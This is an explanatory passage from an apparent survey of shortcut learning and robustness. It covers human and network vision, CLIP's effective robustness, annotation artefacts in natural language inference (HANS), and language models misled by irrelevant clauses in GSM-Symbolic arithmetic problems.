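Most networks made much the same errors, even when their designs differed, perhaps because they shared training data. Two networks with different designs, both trained on ImageNet, agreed more than two with the same design when one was trained on ImageNet and the other on restyled pictures. We would expect this if networks learn the shortcuts in their training data.

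No network in the 2021 comparison chose shape as often as people did, but the difference has since narrowed. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reported the closest match to people's balance of shape and texture up to that time.

*Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) notes that vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, choose shape more often than the image encoders inside them. The wording of the question also affects the choice. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), neutral questions often gave similar results to questions about shape, while questions about texture moved the answers towards texture. These models evidently have information about both cues, so a single measure of how often they choose shape over texture describes them poorly.

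*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) found that standard networks trained in the ordinary way on a reduced version of ImageNet still relied mostly on texture, but that adding guidance from language during training shifted them towards shape.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of earlier comparisons, which averaged over distortion settings. A given setting for blur may be much harder for people than a given setting for noise, so averaging mixes easy and hard conditions. The researchers ranked 65 distortion conditions by how much each lowered people's accuracy, and set aside those in which people were only guessing. Vision-language models made the most consistently human-like errors, but people still agreed with one another more than any model agreed with them.

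The remaining gap depends heavily on the task. In *DistortBench* (2026), which tests whether a viewer can identify the type of distortion in a picture, the best model was right 61.9 per cent of the time, compared with 60.2 per cent for the average person and 65.7 per cent for a majority vote among people.

Models do much worse when a task requires them to combine scattered details or search a picture systematically. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested 11 vision-language models on pictures in which the viewer must join local cues into a whole. On average, the models recognised 18.7 per cent of the targets, compared with 74 to 81 per cent on reference images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) includes tasks such as counting the separate regions in an image. Three people averaged 96.1 per cent on this exam, while GPT-5.5, the best of six leading models, scored 10.6 per cent. These tests measure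 more than object recognition, so they do not contradict the good results on distorted photographs.

### Children and distorted pictures

Large training sets made networks robust, and people may be robust for the same reason, having seen so much over the years. Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2022) tested this in *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness* with 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. If robustness comes from the amount of visual experience alone, young children should be much less robust than adults.

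Each person took part in one of three experiments. In the first, the researchers changed up to 35 per cent of a picture's pixels to black or white, and told the children that somebody had spilled salt and pepper on it. The second used "eidolon" distortions, which smear and displace local detail, and the third used cue-conflict images. Each picture appeared for 0.3 seconds, and the children then pointed to one of 16 icons, with no time limit.

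Even the 4- to 6-year-olds did better on distorted pictures than the two networks trained only on ImageNet. Three networks trained on larger collections did about as well as people, and sometimes better. Accuracy rose with age, but distortion reduced the youngest children's accuracy by nearly the same proportion as the adults'. Much of the difference between young children and adults came from particular categories. For instance, the youngest group recognised 36 per cent of undistorted clocks, while adults recognised 97 per cent.

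Children also recognised things much as adults did. The shape share was 88 per cent at ages 4 to 6 and 97 per cent in adults. It was only 57 per cent for a network trained on 14 million images and 56 per cent for one trained on 940 million. In the noise experiment, the average κ on distorted pictures was 0.36 between people of different age groups and 0.13 between people and networks.

The comparison somewhat favours people, because the noise and eidolon experiments used photographs that at least two adults had recognised in earlier studies. The adult figures are also imprecise, since only three adults took part in each experiment.

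Some kinds of robustness do develop later. *Perceptual reorganization from prior knowledge emerges late in childhood* used two-tone images, which are photographs reduced to patches of black and white. Adults who have seen the original photograph can usually make sense of the two-tone version. Children aged 4 and 5 often found the right features when the outlines were clear, but made large errors when they were broken. When asked to find a hat, many pointed to a different hat-shaped patch.

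### Counting the images a child has seen

Huber and colleagues also estimated how much visual data the children had received. They took the time a child has been awake by age five, about 99.4 million seconds, and multiplied it by 2.56 fixations (pauses of the eyes) per second, a rate measured while children of that age looked at pictures. This gave about 254 million fixations.

Successive fixations often show nearly the same scene, so the researchers also divided this total by 3, 24 and 60. The network's count is uncertain too, because it is trained on the same pictures many times. BiT-M, the network trained on 14 million photographs, went through them 30 times, for 420 million presentations. The last two columns below divide each of these numbers by the child's total.

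| A new image for the child | Images seen by age five | BiT-M's photographs per child's image | BiT-M's presentations per child's image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every fixation | 254 million | 0.06 | 1.7 |
| About every second | 85 million | 0.17 | 5 |
| About every 9 seconds | 10.6 million | 1.3 | 40 |
| About every 23 seconds | 4.2 million | 3.3 | 99 |

The researchers describe their lowest estimate as one new image a minute, but they divided the number of fixations, rather than the number of seconds, by 60. One new image a minute would give only 1.7 million images.

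Depending on the method of counting, the child saw 18 times as many images as BiT-M or 99 times fewer. BiT-M was about as robust as a 6- or 7-year-old, so whether it was less sample-efficient than a child depends on whether repeated photographs count. Repeats probably help, because training usually crops or alters a picture differently each time, but they add less than photographs of new objects. Repeats also add less to a child's experience, and recordings from head-mounted cameras show that toddlers see a few objects very often, so a count of distinct objects would be far lower than a count of fixations.

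The comparison with networks trained only on ImageNet is also not clear-cut, because the children's greater robustness could come partly from more varied data. These networks were trained on 1.28 million different photographs, fewer than even the lowest estimate for a five-year-old.

The conclusion is firmer for the largest network, which was about as robust as a 14-year-old. It trained on 3.6 billion images, more than four times the number of fixations a 14-year-old has made. But this comparison doesn't show how much of that data was necessary. BiT-M was about as robust as a network trained on 940 million images, so much of the data in the larger collections may have been unnecessary for this test. To measure sample efficiency, researchers would have to train the same network on progressively less data until its robustness fell below a child's.

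Image counts also leave out what each learner starts with. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* reports that brain activity already distinguishes object categories at two months. If infants are awake for 11.5 hours a day, as Huber and colleagues assume, a two-month-old has been awake for only about 2.5 million seconds. Evolution may have supplied useful inductive biases, or infants may learn very quickly from what they see.

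A child's visual data also differs in kind from a collection of photographs. It is continuous, it includes many objects the child can touch, and it starts blurred and sharpens as the infant's vision develops. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (2025) trained networks on a schedule that follows the development of human acuity, contrast sensitivity and colour vision. The networks relied on shape more strongly than any reported before and resisted image corruptions better. Part of the difference between children and networks may therefore come from the form and order of what they see rather than the number of images.

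## CLIP: web-scale training and what a test score predicts

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, was one of the networks whose results came close to people's when Burgert and colleagues suppressed texture, colour or shape in photographs. It also recognised objects in sketches, artworks and unusual photographs far better than earlier networks with the same ImageNet score. CLIP was trained on large and varied data from the web, so it is a good test of whether such data stops a network from relying on spurious features.

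### Matching pictures to captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million pictures from the internet, each with its accompanying text. To cover many subjects, they looked for text containing any of 500,000 words and phrases, and kept up to 20,000 pictures for each word or phrase.

CLIP consists of two networks that train together. One turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a list of the same length. The similarity of a picture and a text is the sum of the products of their corresponding numbers, after scaling each list to length 1. Each training step uses 32,768 pictures and their captions, and the task is to work out which caption belongs to which picture. For picture i, the loss is

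loss = −log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) )

where sᵢⱼ is the similarity of picture i and caption j, and τ is a number that controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Suppose there are only three captions, τ is 0.07, and a picture's similarity is 0.3 to its own caption and 0.2 and 0.1 to the others. The network then gives the right caption a probability of 77 per cent, and the loss is 0.26. A matching loss for each caption makes the network find the right picture too.

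Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each image's caption, but it learned much more slowly than a model trained to pick the right caption from a list. Picking is easier because a picture of a dog might come with a joke or a place name, whose exact words are hard to predict.

To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with texts such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and chooses the most similar text. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled examples from the test's own training set.

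### Equal on ImageNet, different elsewhere

The best CLIP model got 76.2 per cent of the ImageNet test pictures right in this way, the same as ResNet-101, a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues then ran seven further tests with newly collected pictures or videos. ResNet-101 made five times as many mistakes on these as on ImageNet pictures of the same categories. The CLIP models reduced the gap in accuracy between ImageNet and the new tests by up to 75 per cent.

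More accurate networks usually do better on new data too, so a fair comparison has to allow for the ImageNet score. Effective robustness does this:

effective robustness = accuracy on new data − β(accuracy on ImageNet)

Here β is the accuracy on new data expected of an ImageNet-trained network with that ImageNet score. For instance, ImageNetV2 is a set of new test pictures collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and most ImageNet-trained networks score about 12 points lower on it than on ImageNet. A network that scores 76 per cent on ImageNet should therefore score about 64 per cent on ImageNetV2. CLIP scored 70.1 per cent, so its effective robustness on that test was about 6 points.

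The table compares CLIP with Noisy Student, which was then the best publicly available ImageNet network. The middle column shows CLIP with a new last layer fitted on ImageNet's training pictures.

| Test | CLIP, zero-shot | CLIP, last layer fitted on ImageNet | Noisy Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 85.4% | 88.3% |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.1% | 75.9% | 80.2% |
| Artworks and other renditions | 88.9% | 84.2% | 74.7% |
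| Sketches | 60.2% | 57.4% | 47.6% |
| ObjectNet (odd angles and backgrounds) | 72.3% | 66.2% | 68.5% |
| Photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 got them wrong | 77.2% | 75.3% | 84.9% |

Zero-shot CLIP was 12 points behind Noisy Student on ImageNet but 14 points ahead on renditions. Part of its advantage across the seven tests comes from being able to use any category name. ImageNet has no "person" label, so on one video test an ImageNet network can only recognise people through its scores for baseball players, bridegrooms and scuba divers, while CLIP can use the word "person" directly. On ObjectNet, using that test's own category names raised CLIP's accuracy by 2.3 points.

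Fitting CLIP's last layer on ImageNet raised accuracy there by 9.2 points but slightly lowered average accuracy on the seven new tests. The same kind of refitting had made networks more robust on Waterbirds, but it used balanced data. OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, compares an ordinary ImageNet network to a student who prepares for an exam by studying only past papers. The refitting result is consistent with this explanation, since the gain was largely confined to ImageNet and its close copy, ImageNetV2. But Radford and colleagues were not confident that the extra 9.2 points came from spurious features. They also warned that a zero-shot model can still use any spurious feature that its web data shares with the test.

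### Training data, captions or method?

CLIP differed from earlier networks in several ways at once. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested five possible causes of CLIP's robustness: the amount of training data, its source, the captions, the wording of the category descriptions at test time, and the matching loss.

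To isolate the effect of the captions, they found the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr. They trained one network to match the pictures to this text and another to predict the pictures' usual category labels. After accounting for ImageNet accuracy, the two networks were about equally robust, and both were far less robust than OpenAI's CLIP.

The researchers then ran the reverse experiment, keeping a varied set of pictures and removing most of the language. They used 15 million Flickr pictures, on which CLIP training was already known to give some robustness. Their alternative model first learned from the pictures alone, by recognising altered copies of the same picture. It then learned ImageNet's categories from the 11 per cent of pictures whose title or description contained exactly one category name.

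| Training on the same 15 million pictures | ImageNet | Average on shifted tests |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, with full captions | 37.9% | 19.9% |
| Pictures alone, then category names | 35.7% | 18.8% |

The other possible causes did not explain CLIP's robustness either. Earlier work had found that training on a random part of a dataset lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged. Rewording the category descriptions helped no more than mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses, and networks trained on ImageNet with similar matching losses had little or no effective robustness. Fang and colleagues conclude that the source of the training pictures explains nearly all of CLIP's robustness. Captions help indirectly because they let developers use varied pictures without paying people to label them.

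This is good evidence that captions are not the main cause of CLIP's robustness, but the networks in these experiments were much less accurate than OpenAI's. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) points this out and treats the cause as an open question. The experiments also do not identify which property of the Flickr pictures helps. Fang and colleagues credit the pictures' diversity, which is plausible, but ImageNet and Flickr collections differ in many other ways.

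### Did the training data contain the test?

Overlap between the test pictures and CLIP's 400 million training pictures from the web probably explains little of its accuracy. Radford and colleagues searched the training data for near-duplicates of pictures in 35 test sets. On average, 3.2 per cent of a test set's pictures had one, and the overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points. CLIP also did well on ObjectNet, whose pictures could not have been in the training data because they date from after it was complete.

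In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed every training picture, duplicate or not, that was more similar to the test pictures than ImageNet's own training pictures are. Networks trained on the remaining data lost little accuracy and were still far more robust than ImageNet-trained networks of equal accuracy, so very similar pictures do not fully explain CLIP's robustness. But the remaining data may have included many less similar sketches and artworks, so the result does not show that CLIP could recognise a sketch without having trained on any.

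*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that overlap may account for at least part of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts. It also found that CLIP was not robust to artificial changes to pictures.

### The price of each extra point

Training data can also help by containing many pictures of the right thing. Udandarao and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, counted how often each concept appeared in the training data of CLIP-style models and compared this with the models' accuracy on it. Accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the count:

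accuracy = a + b · log₁₀(number of training pictures of the concept)

Each equal gain in accuracy therefore requires multiplying the amount of data by the same factor. The table uses invented values, with 20 per cent accuracy at 100 pictures and b equal to 10 points.

| Accuracy | Pictures needed | Extra pictures for the last 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | |
| 30% | 1,000 | 900 |
| 40% | 10,000 | 9,000 |
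| 50% | 100,000 | 90,000 |
| 60% | 1,000,000 | 900,000 |

If b were 5 points, each step would multiply the number of pictures needed by 100 instead of 10, and 60 per cent accuracy would require ten billion pictures of a single concept. In general, a gain of d points multiplies the data needed by 10 to the power d/b. The line must eventually level off, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent.

The trend is across different concepts, and rare ones may also be harder to recognise, as when a rare beetle looks much like a dozen others. Radford and colleagues trained one network on Flickr pictures and another on an equally large sample of their web data, then tested both on the same subjects, which avoids this problem. Averaged over many tests, the two networks had almost the same zero-shot accuracy, 29.6 and 30.0 per cent. But the Flickr network got 48.6 per cent on types of flower, compared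 with 21.7 for the other, and only 3.8 per cent on models of car, compared with 10.9. The researchers suspect that these differences reflect how many flowers and cars each collection contained.

These results are compatible with those of Mayilvahanan and colleagues. A network may need a great many pictures of zebras to recognise zebras well, without needing any that closely resemble the test pictures.

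CLIP does badly on kinds of images that are rare in its training data. It got 88 per cent of MNIST's handwritten digits right, while people get 99.75 per cent. Even logistic regression on the raw pixels, one of the simplest methods, gets 92.5 per cent after training on MNIST.

People can improve a great deal from a single example. Radford and colleagues asked five people to sort 3,669 photographs of cats and dogs into 37 breeds. The five averaged 54 per cent accuracy with no examples and 76 per cent after seeing one picture of each breed, but a second picture made no difference. Almost all the improvement came on photographs they had been unsure about. CLIP scored 93.5 per cent without any examples, but pets appear to be common in its pretraining data, so the scores do not show whether people or CLIP learn from less data. The researchers still concluded that people make much better use of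 a few examples than the methods tried with CLIP.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

The tests on which CLIP did well had mostly been designed to expose the weaknesses of ImageNet networks. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built one to expose CLIP's. They collected photographs of animals from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife sightings, and labelled each background by hand. They kept the kinds of animal for which a small CLIP model's accuracy varied by more than 5 percentage points across backgrounds. For each animal, the photographs with the background that gave the highest accuracy went into the easy group, and those with the background that gave the lowest went into the hard group. The test, called CounterAnimal, has 45 kinds of animal and about 13,000 photographs.

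The small model recognised 98 per cent of polar bears on snow but 71 per cent on grass. For vultures, accuracy fell from 88 per cent against the sky to 42 per cent in trees.

The researchers chose photographs that this model got wrong, so it was bound to do badly. Results for other networks are more informative. In the table, LAION is an open collection of captioned web pictures, and DataComp is a more carefully filtered one.

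| Network | Training data | Easy group | Hard group | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CLIP, used to choose the photographs | LAION, 400 million | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30 |
| Large CLIP | LAION, 400 million | 80.9% | 63.3% | 18 |
| Large CLIP | LAION, 2 billion | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16 |
| Large CLIP | OpenAI, 400 million | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15 |
| Large CLIP | DataComp, 1 billion | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9 |
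| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 8 |

Five times as much LAION data reduced the drop by less than 2 points, while filtered data cut it almost in half. This matches Fang and colleagues' finding that the source of the data matters more than the amount. Larger networks also tended to have smaller drops.

Captions offer no special protection against spurious features, because CLIP is trained to pick out the right caption among thousands and any feature that helps will lower the loss. Snow helps if most captions that mention polar bears accompany snowy pictures. Wang and colleagues proved that a simplified, linear version of CLIP relies on the background when the background goes with the caption often enough and is prominent enough. They also trained CLIP further on pictures in which each kind of object had one particular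 background colour about 80 per cent of the time. The resulting model was no more robust than a network trained on the labels, even when the captions named the colour.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet networks are more robust than CLIP to these spurious features. For example, the OpenAI model and the vision transformer did equally well on the easy group, but the OpenAI model did about 5 points worse on the hard one. However, a test built from one CLIP model's mistakes is likely to be harder for other CLIP models. ImageNet networks might look worse if the photographs were chosen using an ImageNet network's mistakes.

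Later work questions how much of the drop comes from backgrounds. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) separated the animal from its surroundings before classifying it, but for some CLIP models the gap between the groups hardly changed, staying at about 10 points for one model and 6 for another. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes much of the drop to the angle of view, the size of the animal in the picture, and confusion between similar species. A vulture in a tree may be far away with its wings partly folded, while one in the sky has its wings spread. This would also explain why the ImageNet networks did worse on the hard group, even though nobody had chosen the photographs to fool them.

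Other failures of CLIP involve language. *From What to How* (2025) identified over 220 failure cases, including some involving writing in the picture or ambiguous words such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. CLIP resisted spurious visual cues better than simple classifiers trained on labels, but did much worse with ambiguous words and writing in the picture. Larger CLIP models did better overall.

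Wang and colleagues also tested two early chat models that accept pictures, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, on an easier version of the task with 20 possible answers. Their accuracy fell by 8 and 10 points on the hard group. Those models are far behind the leading systems of 2026, so these results are weak evidence about current chat models. *SwordBench* (2026), which tests ways of adjusting a network's internal representation of a picture, still uses the photographs, with the easy group for training and the hard group for testing.

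### Accuracy on the line

CLIP's effective robustness is unusual because a network's score on familiar data normally predicts its score on new data well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found this pattern in variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, satellite images and camera-trap photographs of wildlife. It held across network designs, training settings, amounts of data and lengths of training.

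The relationship is close to a straight line if one first stretches the accuracy scale near 0 and 100 per cent:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy on new data) ≈ a · Φ⁻¹(accuracy on familiar data) + c

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With a = 1 and c = −0.5, for example, networks that score 80, 90 and 95 per cent on familiar data would score 63, 78 and 87 per cent on new data. All three do worse, but their order stays the same. Someone choosing between them could simply take the one with the best familiar score.

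The line summarises past results and does not hold everywhere. Miller and colleagues found weaker relationships for some artificial distortions and for tissue samples from different hospitals. CLIP lies well above the line for ImageNet networks, so the line also depends on the training data. Researchers have to measure the line's position on the new data, which makes it less useful for predicting how a network will do in an untested setting.

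### Equal scores, different behaviour

Even networks at the same point on the line can perform differently on other tests. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) repeatedly trained the same kind of network on the same data, changing only details such as the random starting weights. The networks did equally well on held-out data but differed on stress tests, which use altered or unusual examples to probe particular weaknesses.

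A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different networks that score equally well on held-out data. In the easier version of the cow and camel task, for example, networks could score equally well using any mixture of shape and background. Simplicity bias pushes most networks in the same direction, but chance can still affect the exact mixture each one uses. A developer who trains one network and tests it on held-out data would not notice that the same procedure could have produced different ones.

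### When a better score goes with worse results

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for failures that an average score hides. They trained between 710 and 4,200 networks for each of several tasks and recorded which new examples each network got right. They then used a search program to look for a large group of new examples on which the networks that scored higher on familiar data did worse. The table lists the largest groups for which the correlation between the two scores was about −0.3 or lower.

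| New data | Examples | Largest group with a reversed trend | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Online comments about other groups of people | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Tissue samples, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| Photographs from another collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Tissue samples, another new hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
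| Camera-trap pictures from a new site | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| Sketches | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

For the X-rays, the correlation between familiar and new accuracy was 0.86 over all the new images, but −0.60 within the selected group.

A program that searches through thousands of examples for a reversed trend might find one by chance. To guard against this, Salaudeen and colleagues chose each group using some of the networks and measured the trend on others. The reversal remained when the second set of networks had entirely different designs, though its strength changed. Randomly chosen groups showed the usual positive trend, and the examples that networks most often got wrong showed almost no trend, so the selected examples were not simply the hardest.

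In the camera-trap pictures, the selected group included bobcats that were partly hidden or photographed in infrared, while the remaining pictures tended to show bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Certain conditions of the lining around the lungs were more common in the selected X-rays. But the researchers mostly could not explain what the selected examples had in common, and descriptions generated by language models were unreliable.

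Spurious features would produce such a reversal, because a network that learns them thoroughly does better on familiar data and worse on data where they mislead. Differences in labelling could also cause one. If two hospitals use different rules for what counts as an abnormal X-ray, a network that learns the first hospital's rule more exactly will disagree more often with the second's labels. The test with the hardest examples does not rule this out, because it addresses random labelling errors, not consistent differences in the rules.

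Zero-shot vision-language models did not show the reversal, but Salaudeen and colleagues caution that this is not evidence of robustness. Either the familiar and the new data both came from outside these models' training distribution, or the models' web data may have included both.

### How all three findings fit together

An invented example helps show that the three findings are compatible. Suppose networks A, B and C recognise animals at a new site. B and C had the same training except for their random starting weights.

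| Network | Accuracy on familiar sites | Clear pictures (of 700) | Half-hidden animals (of 200) | Infrared pictures (of 100) | All new pictures (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 420 | 120 | 60 | 600 |
| B | 90% | 590 | 70 | 60 | 720 |
| C | 90% | 590 | 110 | 20 | 720 |

B and C beat A on familiar sites and on the new pictures overall, as Miller and colleagues would expect. B and C have the same score as each other on both, but B recognises three times as many animals in infrared, the kind of difference D'Amour and colleagues found. On the 300 half-hidden and infrared pictures together, A gets 180 right while B and C get 130 each, a reversal like those Salaudeen and colleagues reported. The overall score doesn't show this reversal because most of the new pictures are clear.

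Researchers disagree about what such a reversal means for the usual tests. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, another paper led by Salaudeen, argues that if networks with better scores on familiar data also tend to score better on a test's new data, the test does not contain the harmful changes in spurious features that it is supposed to measure. The opposing view is that a correlation is not spurious if it still helps on the new data as a whole. The disagreement is partly about the meaning of "spurious", as before, and the answer depends on where someone will use the network. In the example, B is the better choice for a site with the same mix of pictures, but A is better for a site where more than about 59 per cent of the pictures are half-hidden or infrared, in the same two-to-one ratio.

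Labelled pictures from the site would help settle the choice between networks A and B. A random sample of 400 would give each network's accuracy a margin of error of about 5 points. That is enough to detect a large difference between the two, but not a fault that affects only a few infrared pictures, which need a separate test.

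## Language models: word overlap, irrelevant clauses and taxi routes

Text contains spurious features too, and researchers can often test for them by changing only one word in a sentence. Some of the earliest evidence came from natural language inference, a task in which a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. Researchers built two large datasets for this task, SNLI and MultiNLI, by giving crowd workers premises and asking them to write a hypothesis for each label.

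In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0 per cent of SNLI and 53.9 per cent of MultiNLI, although nobody should be able to tell whether a hypothesis follows from a premise they haven't seen. Always giving the most common label would get 34.3 and 35.4 per cent.

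The crowd workers' habits explain this. To contradict a premise, they often used a word such as "nobody" or "never", or described someone sleeping, which rules out most activities. To write a neutral hypothesis, they added a reason or a purpose. To write a hypothesis that followed from the premise, they replaced "dog" with "animal" or an exact number with "some". The SNLI instructions may have encouraged these substitutions, because their sample answer for two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors." Researchers call such patterns annotation artefacts, meaning regularities that come from how people wrote or labelled the data.

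One of the best systems of the time, which read both sentences, correctly answered 93.4 per cent of the SNLI questions that the hypothesis-only classifier had got right, and 72.7 per cent of the rest. This suggests that it used the same cues, although the remaining questions may also be harder for other reasons.

Deleting the easy examples would not remove the artefacts. If every contradiction containing "no" is deleted, the word appears only under the other two labels and becomes a cue for those. Replacing the crowd workers with language models does not help either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypotheses written by language models also contain cues to the label. A classifier trained on one model's hypotheses worked better on other models' hypotheses than on those in SNLI, so the models seem to produce similar cues.

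### Word overlap

A system given both the premise and the hypothesis can still take a shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that systems answer "entailment" whenever the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis. In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 examples support this rule and 261 contradict it, so the rule gives the right answer 89 per cent of the time it applies. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a system could handle those with another shortcut.

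McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS, with 30,000 sentence pairs in which the premise always contains every word of the hypothesis. The hypothesis follows from the premise in half of the pairs. It doesn't follow, for example, when the premise is "The doctor was paid by the actor" and the hypothesis is "The doctor paid the actor".

HANS also tests for two narrower versions of the rule. The first is that a premise entails any run of consecutive words in it, so "The doctor near the actor danced" would wrongly entail that the actor danced. The second is that a premise entails any complete clause in it, so "If the artist slept, the actor ran" would wrongly entail that the artist slept.

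The table compares BERT, a leading language model at the time, with ESIM, an older design. The researchers trained both on MultiNLI. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on HANS.

| Test | BERT | ESIM |
|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84% | 77% |
| Shared words, hypothesis follows | 95% | 98% |
| Shared words, hypothesis does not follow | 16% | 1% |
| Consecutive words, hypothesis follows | 99% | 100% |
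| Consecutive words, hypothesis does not follow | 4% | 2% |
| Complete clause, hypothesis follows | 98% | 99% |
| Complete clause, hypothesis does not follow | 16% | 1% |

People found some of these sentences hard too. Three linguists averaged 97 per cent on a sample, but 95 crowd workers averaged only 76 per cent, even after the researchers excluded 105 others who had failed simple control questions. The crowd workers did about equally well whether the hypothesis followed (75 per cent) or not (77 per cent). Nearly all the systems' errors were on pairs where it did not follow, an imbalance that difficulty alone would not produce.

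The researchers then added 30,000 examples, built from the same sentence patterns as HANS, to the training data. BERT's accuracy rose to 100 per cent on every part of HANS and stayed about the same on MultiNLI. They also tested BERT on a separate set of sentence pairs that compared two things. On pairs where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, its accuracy rose from 28 to 73 per cent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 per cent for long ones.

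The repair could also create a new shortcut. In one experiment, the added examples included passive sentences only where the hypothesis did not follow. BERT then misclassified every passive pair in which the hypothesis did follow, probably because it had learned to treat the passive as a sign of non-entailment.

Researchers had to suspect that models relied on word overlap before they could test for it. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search for such cues. A language model proposes cues and writes a short program to detect each one. Statistical tests then select the cues that are associated with a particular label. A language model removes each selected cue from some examples while preserving their meaning, to test whether the classifier's answer changes. On MultiNLI, the method rediscovered word overlap and negation. BERT relied on 9 of 10 cues, and RoBERTa, a later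 model of the same type, on 6. Refitting the last layer on data balanced for these cues, as Kirichenko and colleagues did for Waterbirds, raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 points.

### Irrelevant clauses in arithmetic problems

Large language models can answer questions without training on a dataset made for the task, but their web training data may contain the test questions. GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems, has been public since 2021. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of its problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. A model should do as well on the new versions as on the originals if it has learned to solve such problems, and worse if it has memorised the answers.

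They also made versions with more steps. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so the answer is $31. A harder version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, for a total of $24. A still harder one also takes 25 per cent off bills above $10, which leaves $18.

The last set adds a clause that should not affect the answer. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

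The table gives average accuracy for five of the 25 models. The o1 models were early reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-27b | 92.0% | 88.3% | 63.4% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
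| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 89.1% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers generally hurt performance more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. This conclusion fits the results for Phi-3-mini better than those for o1-preview, which did about as well with two added clauses as without them.

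Irrelevant clauses misled every model, and examples in the prompt only partly helped. The prompt contained eight solved versions of the same problem, none with an irrelevant clause, followed by the version that had one. The examples barely helped some models, although they helped a few of the weaker ones a lot.

These scores are out of date, because all of these models are far behind the leading systems of 2026. By 2024 the best models could already largely handle changed names and numbers, and o1-preview could handle the extra steps. The irrelevant clause remained a weakness, though it lowered o1-preview's score by 15 points, compared with 32 for GPT-4o. Measuring how much of this weakness remains in current reasoning models would require testing them on newly written problems of this kind.

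### Disputed statistics

Critics have questioned whether the small drops in score when problems are given new names and numbers are real. Phi-3-mini scored 85 per cent on the original problems and averaged 80.7 per cent on the 50 new sets, with a standard deviation of 2.94 points. Mirzadeh and colleagues treated the 85 as exact and asked whether the average of the new sets differed from it. The standard error of that average is 2.94/√50, or 0.42 points, so the gap of 4.3 points is about ten standard errors.

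Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in 2025 that the 85% score is also an estimate, based on only 100 problems. Its standard error is √(0.85 × 0.15/100), or 3.6 points, so the gap is about 1.2 standard errors and could easily be due to chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under this assumption.

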